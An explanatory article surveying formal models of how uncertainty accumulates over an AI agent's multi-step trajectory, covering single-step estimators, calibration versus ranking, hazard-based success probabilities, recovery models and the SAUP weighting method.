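# How uncertainty accumulates over an AI agent's trajectory: the formal models and their evidence

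## Agent trajectories and the uncertainty of a single step

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a web search or a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the model's input before the next step. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations, from the task to the end of the run. Researchers use two kinds of number to describe uncertainty in a trajectory. A step uncertainty measures how unsure the model is about one action, given the history so far. A trajectory score is a single number for the whole run that should be higher when the agent is more likely to fail the task.

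Most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty were developed for single questions with single answers, but an agent's doubt about an early action may matter a great deal ten steps later. Uncertainty propagation means any rule that lets the uncertainty of earlier steps affect the score of later steps or of the whole trajectory. Two formal models of it are discussed below. *SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, December 2024) averages the step uncertainties with weights that depend on the agent's situation. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, June 2025) splits a step's uncertainty into a part that arises at that step and a part inherited from earlier decisions. Both models start from uncertainty estimates for single steps.

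### A trajectory that goes wrong early

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a format that many agents follow. The model writes a thought, which is free text with no effect outside the model, then writes an action and receives an observation. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their problem with an agent of this kind. A user asks whether footage from her security cameras, which shows a neighbour entering her garage without permission, can serve as evidence in court. The agent searches for surveillance law and finds a definition of surveillance about intelligence gathering and crime prevention. It reasons from this definition that the footage qualifies, and answers yes. It has not looked up privacy law or the rules on admissible evidence, and its answer is wrong.

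Estimated uncertainty at the last step may well be low, because "yes" follows easily from that definition in the model's input. The estimate is based on p(y | h), the probability of an output y given the history h, and h includes the inadequate search as if it had found all the relevant law. A low value means that the history nearly determines the next output, but the history itself may be flawed.

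Yao and colleagues recorded their agent trying to find out which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first. Its search for "San Marco" returned a district of Venice; the agent noted this and moved on. Its search for "About Time" found no page of that name. The agent then took About Time to be a 2013 film and answered, without hedging, that San Marco came first. It had learned nothing about either game, but its answer happened to match the answer key, so a benchmark that checks only final answers counts the run as a success. When Yao and colleagues sorted 50 failed trajectories by hand, they attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

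Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe how an early choice made with low confidence, such as the wrong tool, can "poison" everything after it and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. Although final confidence can mislead badly in a single trajectory, it can still be a strong signal across many. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models to state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. The confidence stated at the final step separated failures from successes better than the mean or the maximum over all steps did. They attribute this to the model summing up the history itself when asked at the end.

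### Estimators for one step

Let the output y at some step consist of L tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. The model assigns a probability to each token zᵢ given the history and the tokens before it. The length-normalised negative log-likelihood is

−(1/L) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁, h).

With natural logarithms, four tokens of probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a value of 0.28. Without the division by L, the value would be 1.13, and an action twice as long with the same token probabilities would score 2.25, so length alone would raise the score. Zhao and colleagues use this quantity as their step score, taken over the thought and the action together. Their printed formula omits the minus sign, which is needed for larger numbers to mean more uncertainty. Computing the score requires access to token probabilities but no extra model calls.

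The negative log-likelihood concerns the one output that the model produced. Predictive entropy averages over everything the model might have produced:

H(y | h) = −Σ p(y | h) log p(y | h) ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | h).

The first sum runs over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute, so the second runs over N sampled outputs instead. This requires N generations per step, plus the token probabilities.

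A known weakness of predictive entropy is that it treats paraphrases as disagreement. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.2 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon". The entropy over these four texts is 1.28. Semantic entropy first groups outputs that mean the same thing and adds up the probabilities in each group. It then takes the entropy over the groups, here 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.33. Duan and colleagues write the sampling estimate as a plain average of −log p over the groups found, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one and yields 1.20 in this example. Two implementations of "semantic entropy" may therefore give quite different values for the same step.

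Grouping by meaning usually requires a second model to judge whether two sentences imply each other. Actions are harder to group than answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that two different database queries may return the same rows, and that two identical calls to a web service may return different results if the world has changed in between.

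Uncertainty can also be measured by agreement among samples, without using the model's probabilities. One version samples several outputs for the same step and calculates the share that differ from the most common one. If seven of ten samples choose the same search, the step uncertainty is 0.3. Another version reruns the whole task and compares the final answers. Li and colleagues did this with eight runs per task, and note that it cannot help during a trajectory because it needs finished runs.

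Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain. When prompted, the model writes a confidence score from 0 to 100 beside each action, and the uncertainty is 100 minus that score. This works with any model that returns text. However, the scores tend to be high, round numbers, and they have less theoretical support than entropy.

| Estimator | Access needed | Model calls per step |
|---|---|---|
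| Length-normalised negative log-likelihood | Token probabilities | The step itself |
| Predictive entropy | Token probabilities | N samples |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text alone if counts replace them | N samples, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Agreement among samples | Text | N samples |
| Stated confidence | Text | The step itself, with a few extra tokens |

These differences matter more for agents than for question answering. Sampling ten times at each step of a 20-step trajectory takes 200 generations instead of 20. Access to token distributions is also a constraint. Li and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights because they could not get the distributions they needed from closed models.

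### Ignorance and ambiguity

High uncertainty at a step may mean that the model cannot identify the right action, or that several actions are right. For example, an agent that could sensibly open either of two files first will split its probability between them, which does no harm. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this ambiguity as an open problem, since the uncertainty value alone is not enough to determine the cause.

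Statistics has a standard distinction for this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is the noise or ambiguity that remains. Write θ for a model's parameters and suppose that the training data leave many settings of θ plausible, each with its own predictive distribution p. Lin and colleagues state the split of predictive entropy as

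H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I(y; θ).

E is the average over the plausible parameter settings. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual settings' predictions, which is the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between the output y and the parameters θ, or how much knowing θ would reduce the entropy of y. This is the epistemic part, and it is large when plausible models disagree.

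Total uncertainty alone doesn't show whether each model is unsure or the models disagree. Suppose there are two equally plausible models and two possible actions. If both models give each action probability 0.5, the total is 0.69, the average entropy is also 0.69, and the epistemic part is zero. If instead one model is certain of the first action and the other is certain of the second, their averaged prediction still gives each action probability 0.5, so the total is still 0.69. But neither model has any entropy of its own, so the whole 0.69 is epistemic.

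A deployed agent normally runs on one fixed model. With a single setting of θ there is nothing to average over, so the equation reduces to H(p) = H(p) + 0 and the epistemic part is zero. All the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Sampling the same model a hundred times does not help, because every sample uses the same θ. Estimating the epistemic part requires a stand-in for a range of models, such as several fine-tuned variants. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies the split to written reasoning and only approximates the epistemic part.

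As a result, papers use the word "epistemic" inconsistently. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies it to a single model's flat output distribution on a question the model cannot answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) applies it to the variation from rephrasing the prompt, and calls the spread at a fixed prompt aleatoric. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) takes the stricter view that predictive entropy does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

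Some of this looseness is hard to avoid. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model of analysis and on the experiments available. A coin toss is much less random to someone who has measured the coin's motion than to a bystander. An agent can often run such experiments, for example by repeating a query to an unreliable service or asking the user what an ambiguous request meant. The distinction matters because an agent should respond to a vague request by asking the user and to a missing fact by searching, and it can't tell from a single uncertainty total which response it needs.

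### Ranking failures and stating probabilities

Calibration and ranking are two separate qualities of a trajectory score. A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of trajectories with a stated failure probability of 0.3 fail. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by bin size. AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

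In an example with five trajectories, three succeed, with scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.18, and two fail, with scores of 0.15 and 0.20. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one failure and one success (the exception is 0.15 against 0.18), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. But the scores are far too low as failure probabilities, because they average 0.15 while 40% of the trajectories fail.

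Multiplying every score by 8/3 brings the average to 0.40 and leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order has not changed. A score of 0.40 for every trajectory would match the overall failure rate exactly and have an AUROC of 0.5, since it ranks nothing. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, responds to both qualities, and lower is better. It is 0.28 for the original scores, 0.24 for the constant and 0.20 for the rescaled scores. By that measure the original scores do worse than a constant that contains no information about any particular run, despite ranking the runs well. (Five trajectories are of course far too few to test calibration in earnest.)

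In real data, too, calibration can improve without the score getting better at finding failures. Zhang and colleagues took agents' last-step token confidence on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and corrected it with temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using one constant fitted on examples with known outcomes. The expected calibration error fell from 0.424 to 0.139, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610. Because AUROC can stay nearly the same while calibration changes this much, a high AUROC doesn't justify reading a score of 0.3 as a 30% risk.

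### Simple ways to combine steps

The simplest trajectory scores apply one arithmetic rule to the step uncertainties. Suppose an agent's four steps have uncertainties of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an uncertain first search followed by more confident steps. The last-step rule gives 0.1, the mean 0.25 and the maximum 0.6. The root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value, gives 0.32. It lies between the mean and the maximum because squaring gives large values more weight. The product rule multiplies the steps' confidences, here one minus each uncertainty, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.26, or an uncertainty of 0.74. The table compares this trajectory with three variations.

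| Rule | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | Same values, reversed | 0.25 at every step | First trajectory plus four steps at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Root mean square | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| One minus product of confidences | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Only the last-step rule depends on the order of the steps, because it ignores every step but the last. The other four rules propagate uncertainty in the broad sense, since early uncertainty affects the total, but they give the same score whether the uncertainty arose at the first search or the final answer. They don't represent a bad search making the later steps worse.

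Trajectory length also affects both scores. Four easy steps after the mistake lower the mean uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.18, even though they don't correct the mistake. The product of the step confidences instead penalises longer trajectories, and twenty steps at a confidence of 0.95 give only 0.36. If long trajectories also fail more often, a rule of this kind can achieve a good AUROC largely because its score depends on the number of steps.

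Researchers have used all of these rules. Duan and colleagues apply the mean and the root mean square to their single-step baselines, and Oh and colleagues trace the product and the minimum of step probabilities to earlier work on grading chains of reasoning. The best rule seems to depend on the estimator it is used with. In tests by Li and colleagues, the last step performed best most often for stated confidence, while the maximum did so for token entropy. Of these rules, only the product looks like a probability of success (0.26 in the first trajectory), and it is one only if each confidence is the true probability that its step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did.

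## Probability theory: when step confidences give the chance that a whole task succeeds

The product rule gives an agent with 20 steps at 0.95 each only a 0.36 chance of completing its task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states the assumptions behind this calculation, which are that every step has the same accuracy whatever happened at the others and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of success then falls to s after ln s / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy of each step. It reaches one half after about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so a small gain in step accuracy allows a much longer task.

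Real agents break both assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the product only as a baseline, because dependence between steps can push the true chance of success well above or below it and because an agent may recover from an error. Dependence and recovery have different effects, so we consider dependence first and assume for now that every failure is final.

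### Steps that depend on each other

When a task succeeds only if every step does, multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong chance of success, even if each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step example in which a hidden fair coin decides both steps (their Proposition 1). In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. In the other version, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 succeeds on tails. The confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

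The product leaves out the correlation between the steps. Let p₁ and p₂ be the steps' marginal success probabilities, meaning their success rates over all runs, whatever happened earlier. If ρ is the correlation between Y₁ and Y₂, then

P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 1) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the task succeeds with probability 0.855 instead of 0.81. Step 2 still succeeds in 90% of all runs, but it succeeds 95% of the time after a successful first step and 45% of the time after a failed one.

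When an early error makes later errors more likely, the true chance that the whole task succeeds is higher than the product of the steps' marginal success rates, because those rates already include the later errors. Twenty steps with a success rate of 0.95 each have an average of one failed step per run, however the failures are distributed. If the steps are independent, 64% of runs have at least one failure. If failures cluster, more of them fall in the same runs, so more runs have none.

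If each of a task's 20 steps has a marginal success rate of 0.95, the success rate for the whole task can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, depending on how failures are distributed across runs. The rate is 0.95 if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, and 0 if every run contains exactly one failed step. If steps fail independently, it is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. Differences in difficulty between tasks can raise it. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with steps that never fail, and half are hard, with steps that each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another. Each step's marginal rate is still 0.95, but easy tasks always succeed and hard ones succeed with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so the overall success rate is 0.56.

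### The exact product

The chance that two steps both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did. Repeating this for n steps gives the probability R that the whole task succeeds:

R = P(Y₁ = 1) × P(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) × … × P(Yₙ = 1 | Y₁ = … = Yₙ₋₁ = 1) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ).

Here λₜ is the hazard, the probability that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. This product is exact however the steps depend on each other. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the hazards are 0.1 and 0.05, so the chance that both steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In the first version of the coin example, the hazards are 1/2 and 0, so the chance of success is 1/2. In the second version, they are 1/2 and 1, so the chance is 0.

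Multiplying step probabilities therefore gives the chance that the whole task succeeds, provided each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that no earlier step failed. This probability is one minus the hazard, and it has to be measured only on runs with no earlier failure. A step accuracy measured over all runs also includes runs that had already gone wrong. An agent can't easily supply the right probability because it often doesn't know whether its history contains a mistake, as when the agent mistook the board game About Time for a film and didn't notice.

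R is also a forecast made before the run starts. With a hazard of 0.05, an agent that has completed 15 of 20 steps without failure will finish the task with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. By then the product of its step confidences has dropped to 0.46, and that product will end at 0.36 even if every step succeeds. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration for whole trajectories separately at each checkpoint. Among runs that reach step t with an estimated success probability r, a fraction r should succeed.

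### The error from using marginal rates

Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues gives the gap between R and the product of marginal rates. Write qₖ = 1 − λₖ for the chance that step k succeeds after a run without failures, and pₖ for its marginal rate. The first step has no past, so q₁ = p₁. For three steps, replacing one factor at a time gives

q₁q₂q₃ − p₁p₂p₃ = q₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃ + q₁q₂(q₃ − p₃).

The term q₁q₂p₃ appears on the right once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For n steps,

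R − p₁p₂ … pₙ = Σₖ Rₖ₋₁ (qₖ − pₖ) pₖ₊₁ … pₙ,

where k runs from 2 to n and Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed. Take marginal rates of 0.9 with q₂ = 0.95 and q₃ = 0.97. The product of marginals is 0.729 and R is 0.829. The two terms of the sum are 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405 and 0.855 × 0.07 = 0.0599, which add up to the gap of 0.100.

All the factors around (qₖ − pₖ) lie between 0 and 1, so dropping them gives an upper bound: the gap is at most the sum of |qₖ − pₖ|, here 0.12. Each difference in turn depends on the correlation ρₖ between the success of step k and the event that no earlier step failed:

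qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁).

If every ρₖ is positive, every term is positive, and the product of marginals is too low.

The bound is useful only for short tasks or very weak dependence. Its last factor grows as failure-free runs become rare, from 0.33 when Rₖ₋₁ is 0.9 to 2.5 when it is 0.135. In an example with 20 steps and a hazard of 0.1 per step, Lin and colleagues find that the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13. It is then uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

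Their calculation holds the hazard fixed, although positive correlation would lower it. If the marginal rates stay at 0.9 instead and each ρₖ is 0.13, R is 0.28 and the product is 0.12. The gap is therefore 0.16, while the bound on it is 0.77. The bound is loose because it drops the weight Rₖ₋₁, which shrinks as the last factor grows. The identity is exact at any length.

In practice, users multiply the confidences that the agent reports, which may differ from the steps' marginal success rates. The product can therefore be wrong because of miscalibration as well as dependence between steps. If the agent is overconfident, the reported product is higher than the product of the marginal rates. Positive dependence raises the true success rate above the product of the marginal rates, so it can't by itself explain a reported product that is too high. In the one question-answering setting where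 Lin and colleagues found positive dependence, the effect of overconfidence was about nine times as large as that of dependence.

### Estimating hazards

Hazards become harder to measure as a task goes on, because we can estimate each step's hazard only from runs that have not already failed. If the hazard is 0.05 at every step, about 377 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 and 81 reach step 50. The standard error of the estimated hazard grows from 0.007 at the first step to 0.024 at the fiftieth, about half the hazard itself.

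The simplest approach is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this assumption to tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Ord measured length by the time a human needs, not by agent steps. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should then be 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR's estimate of this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed,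 and that agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, for example, each task has a constant hazard, but the runs that reach step 20 without failing are mostly on easy tasks, so the pooled hazard falls from 0.05 at the first step to 0.012 at the last. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that many curves of success against task length fit both constant hazards that differ between tasks and hazards that rise within each task.

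Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If each task has a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. In an earlier release of METR's data, pairs of runs by five frontier models both succeeded more often than this, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also suggests another reason the runs may agree, which is that human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Distinguishing between these explanations would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

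### What counts as a successful step

All these formulas need a label for each step, which can be assigned in two ways. A local label marks a step as successful if it achieves its own goal, such as finding a relevant page. A survival label marks a step as successful if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. Process reward models grade the steps of a solution, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes judging whether the current step is correct from estimating whether the right answer can still be reached.

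A grader can often check a local label immediately. But a run of local successes doesn't guarantee that the whole task succeeds, and the labels become hard to assign after the first mistake. The agent with the security-camera question reasoned correctly from an inadequate definition of surveillance, so it's unclear whether that reasoning step was a success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this problem by recording only the position of the first error, because what counts as "correct" may be ambiguous after that point.

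With survival labels, the task succeeds exactly when every step does. In the second coin example, a successful first step makes the second step fail, so the survival label of step 1 is always 0 and a confidence of 1/2 is no longer calibrated. But multiplying calibrated step confidences can still give the wrong probability, contrary to Lin and colleagues' conclusion that survival labels remove this problem. In the first coin example, both survival labels are 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so the marginal rates still multiply to 1/4 when the true success rate is 1/2.

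Survival labels make the steps highly dependent, because a task that is out of reach stays out of reach. With a constant hazard of 0.05, the marginal rate at step t is 0.95ᵗ. Multiplying these rates over 20 steps gives about 0.00002, but the true success rate is 0.36. Only multiplying one minus the hazard at each step gives the right answer under either convention.

Researchers also cannot observe survival labels during a run, so they estimate them by letting a model continue from the same point several times. *SCAN* (2025) describes a common rule that accepts a step if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and notes that the label then reflects the ability of the model that writes the continuations. The rule is also noisy. With eight continuations that each have a 0.1 chance of success, the same step would pass in 57% of trials and fail in the rest. Using the share of successful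 continuations avoids the all-or-nothing label, but *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that this share also varies from one set of samples to the next. With eight continuations and a true success probability of 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.18.

### Agents that recover

Both of Lin and colleagues' propositions assume that no later step repairs a failure, but agents do repair some failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, separates temporary errors from those that lead to failure. It calls an error unrecoverable if no recovery was observed, even if recovery was possible.

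The simplest model of recovery has two states, on track and off track. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.05 at each step, and one that is off track recovers with probability 0.2. If xₜ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = 0.95xₜ + 0.2(1 − xₜ) = 0.2 + 0.75xₜ.

Starting on track, this gives xₜ = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75ᵗ.

| Steps | On track, no recovery | On track, recovery probability 0.2 |
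|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The long-run value is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so either halving the error probability or doubling the recovery probability raises it to 0.89.

Recovery also makes the timing of an error matter. An agent that is off track after step 1 is back on track at step 20 with probability 0.80, almost the same as if it had never gone wrong. If it is off track after step 19, the probability is only 0.2. Without recovery, either error would make the task fail. A trajectory score that ignores step order can't distinguish the two cases.

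Other researchers have published the same equation for models that repeatedly revise an answer. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives the long-run share of correct answers from the chances of improving and spoiling a solution. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two probabilities from a single round of revision and uses them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. In these tests the model saw only its latest answer, so earlier rounds could have no direct effect. An agent's history usually contains its old mistakes, which makes a constant recovery rate harder to justify.

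The two-state model also assumes that an agent can always recover. Wang and colleagues add a third state, permanent failure, for errors such as a message that the agent can't unsend. In their illustration, an agent with no errors so far makes one with probability 0.03 per step, and an uncorrected error becomes permanent failure with probability 0.05 per step. After 100 steps, the chance of having avoided permanent failure is about 0.1 without recovery and 0.6 with a recovery probability of 0.25. With recovery, the chance still shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, but the long-run hazard of permanent failure is about 0.005 per step instead of 0.03, so the half-life is 150 steps instead of 23.

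Markov chains are models in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) estimates such chains from records of agents' steps. Its method sorts steps into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often each state leads to another, to success or to failure. The run ends at success or failure, so a larger step budget can only raise the chance of success. If there is a single working state and each step has a 0.08 probability of success and a 0.02 probability of failure, the agent succeeds within 20 steps with probability 0.70, and eventually with probability 0.80.

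Tran-Truong and Le include two tests of whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. The first compares predicted and observed times to success, and the second checks whether also knowing the previous state improves the fit. On 15 artificial datasets in which the previous state did matter, only the second test detected this, and it did so in all 15. On held-out records from seven simulated agent systems, the fitted chains predicted the chance of success within any given number of steps with an error of at most 0.053. The simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but Tran-Truong and Le have not yet tested it on raw agent records from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

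## SAUP: a weighted average of step uncertainties

The exact formula for a task's chance of success needs the hazard at every step, which an agent can rarely supply. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) instead multiplies each step's uncertainty by a situational weight, which should be larger when the agent has strayed from the task, and averages the products. The resulting score is meant for ranking trajectories and is not a probability of failure.

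Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, revised the original preprint for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In both versions, the score of a trajectory with N steps is

U = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)² ),

where Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i and Wᵢ is its situational weight. This is the root mean square of the weighted uncertainties. Both versions also mention an extra "logical term" for numerical stability but give no formula for it, so the printed equation is not quite the whole calculation.

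### Step uncertainty in the two versions

The preprint's step score is meant to be the length-normalised negative log-likelihood of the thought and action together. For L tokens with probabilities pᵢ, however, the printed formula is

Uₙ = (1/L) Πᵢ pᵢ = (1/L) Σᵢ log pᵢ.

The two sides are not equal, because the product needs a logarithm in front of it. For four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the left side is 0.081 and the right side is −0.28. The missing minus sign doesn't affect the trajectory score, because the values are squared. Using the product without the logarithm would distort the score, because the product grows as the model becomes more confident.

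The ACL version replaces this formula with the sum of two predictive entropies, one for the thought and one for the action, each divided by its own length. This gives short actions more influence. Suppose a thought has 40 tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.1, and the action after it has 5 tokens with an average of 1.0. Pooling the tokens, as in the preprint, gives 0.2, which is close to the thought's average even though the action is much less certain. Adding the two averages gives 1.1.

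A smaller flaw in the new formula is that it conditions the action on the question and the earlier steps but not on the thought the model has just written. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two thoughts, each of which determines a different action. Ignoring length normalisation, the thought has an entropy of 0.69, and so does the action when the thought is unknown. Their sum is 1.39, but the joint entropy of the thought and action is only 0.69.

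The two versions report the same AUROC values, to three decimals, in every table. Both also mark predictive entropy as unavailable for GPT-4o but give SAUP results for that model. It seems likely that the experiments used the preprint's step score and that only its description changed.

### Two distances from the task

SAUP uses two distances to judge whether an agent has strayed. The first, Dₐ, compares the whole trajectory so far with the question. The ACL version calls it inquiry drift and illustrates it with an agent asked whether coffee helps with weight loss. The agent starts with caffeine and metabolism, moves on to appetite, then checks whether weight-loss programmes recommend coffee, and concludes that coffee must work. It is confident at every step, even though its searches move further from the question.

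The second distance, Dₒ, which the ACL version calls the inference gap, compares the action with the observation that comes back. In the paper's example of this gap, an agent investigating whether drinking water improves concentration reads that caffeine has a more noticeable effect and infers that water has none.

Zhao and colleagues compute both distances with RoBERTa, a language model that scores text instead of writing it, fine-tuned on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. The preprint defines the distance as "the inverse" of this model's score s, which could mean 1 − s or 1/s. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a score of 0.01 gives a distance of 0.99 under the first reading and 100 under the second, enough for one step to outweigh all the others. The ACL version omits the sentence and does not clarify which reading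 is correct.

A reading-comprehension score is also an imperfect measure of whether the agent is on course. The text may match the question poorly early in a good trajectory, because the agent hasn't yet found the answer, and may match it well when the trajectory contains a plausible wrong answer. RoBERTa also normally accepts only 512 tokens at once, and neither version explains which part of a longer trajectory to keep.

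### From distances to weights

The simplest weights ignore the distances and depend only on position, with later steps counting more. Neither version gives a formula, but suppose three steps have weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Uncertainties of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 then give a score of 0.24, while 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.47. Giving early uncertainty less weight suits an agent that often recovers from mistakes, but not the security-camera case, where an inadequate first search caused the damage.

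The plain-distance weight is the sum of the two distances, Wₙ = Dₐ + Dₒ. A hybrid weight combines this sum with the step's position. Because Dₐ covers the whole trajectory so far, an irrelevant search can raise the weights of later steps as well as its own. This is one of the few ways SAUP carries an early problem forward.

The fourth source of weights, a hidden Markov model, had the highest AUROC of the four in seven of Zhao and colleagues' nine tests. Later work has often used simpler weights. *LProp* (2026) used the plain distance to compare SAUP with other methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, by Almeida, Dasari and colleagues, replaced the learned distances with signals from the model provider's interface and hand-chosen weights for different kinds of action.

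### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on something unobserved. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces it with a climatologist who wants to know which days of a past summer were hot, but has only a diary of how many ice creams someone ate each day. The weather is the hidden state, and the numbers of ice creams are the observations. The model consists of the probability of each kind of weather on the first day, the probabilities of changing from one kind to another or staying the same, and the probability of each number of ice creams in each kind of weather. It assumes that the weather follows a Markov chain and that the number of ice creams depends only on that day's weather. A day with two ice creams might have been hot or cold, but the numbers eaten on neighbouring days can make one more likely.

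In SAUP, the hidden state is whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course, and the observations are the distances. Since a distance can take any value, each state has a smooth probability distribution over distances, built from bell curves, instead of a table of probabilities.

A simplified example with two states shows why the model might improve on the plain distance. Suppose an agent starts on course with probability 0.9 and switches between on course and off course with probability 0.1 at each step. Steps have a small distance 80% of the time when the agent is on course and 20% of the time when it is off course. After four small distances, the agent is off course with probability 0.04. If the distances are small, large, large and small, that probability is 0.34. The plain-distance rule gives the last step the same weight in both trajectories because its distance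 is the same. The hidden Markov model also uses the earlier distances, which in the second trajectory indicate that the agent had probably strayed and may not have returned.

The ACL version gives an example of this. The agent must find the birthplace of the senator for the first of 62 districts in a state senate. Its searches fail and then return a Scottish baronet, so it looks up Barack Obama and answers Honolulu. At the final step, the uncertainty and both distances are low, but the hidden state is still far off course.

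Zhao and colleagues label the states by hand and then train the model with the Baum-Welch algorithm, but they don't explain in either version of the paper how the labels are used in training. Baum-Welch takes unlabelled sequences, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The labels might provide its starting values or identify which learned state is which. Zhao and colleagues chose this model over neural networks because it needs little training data, though they acknowledge that the labels are expensive and prone to error, and may not carry over to more complex settings.

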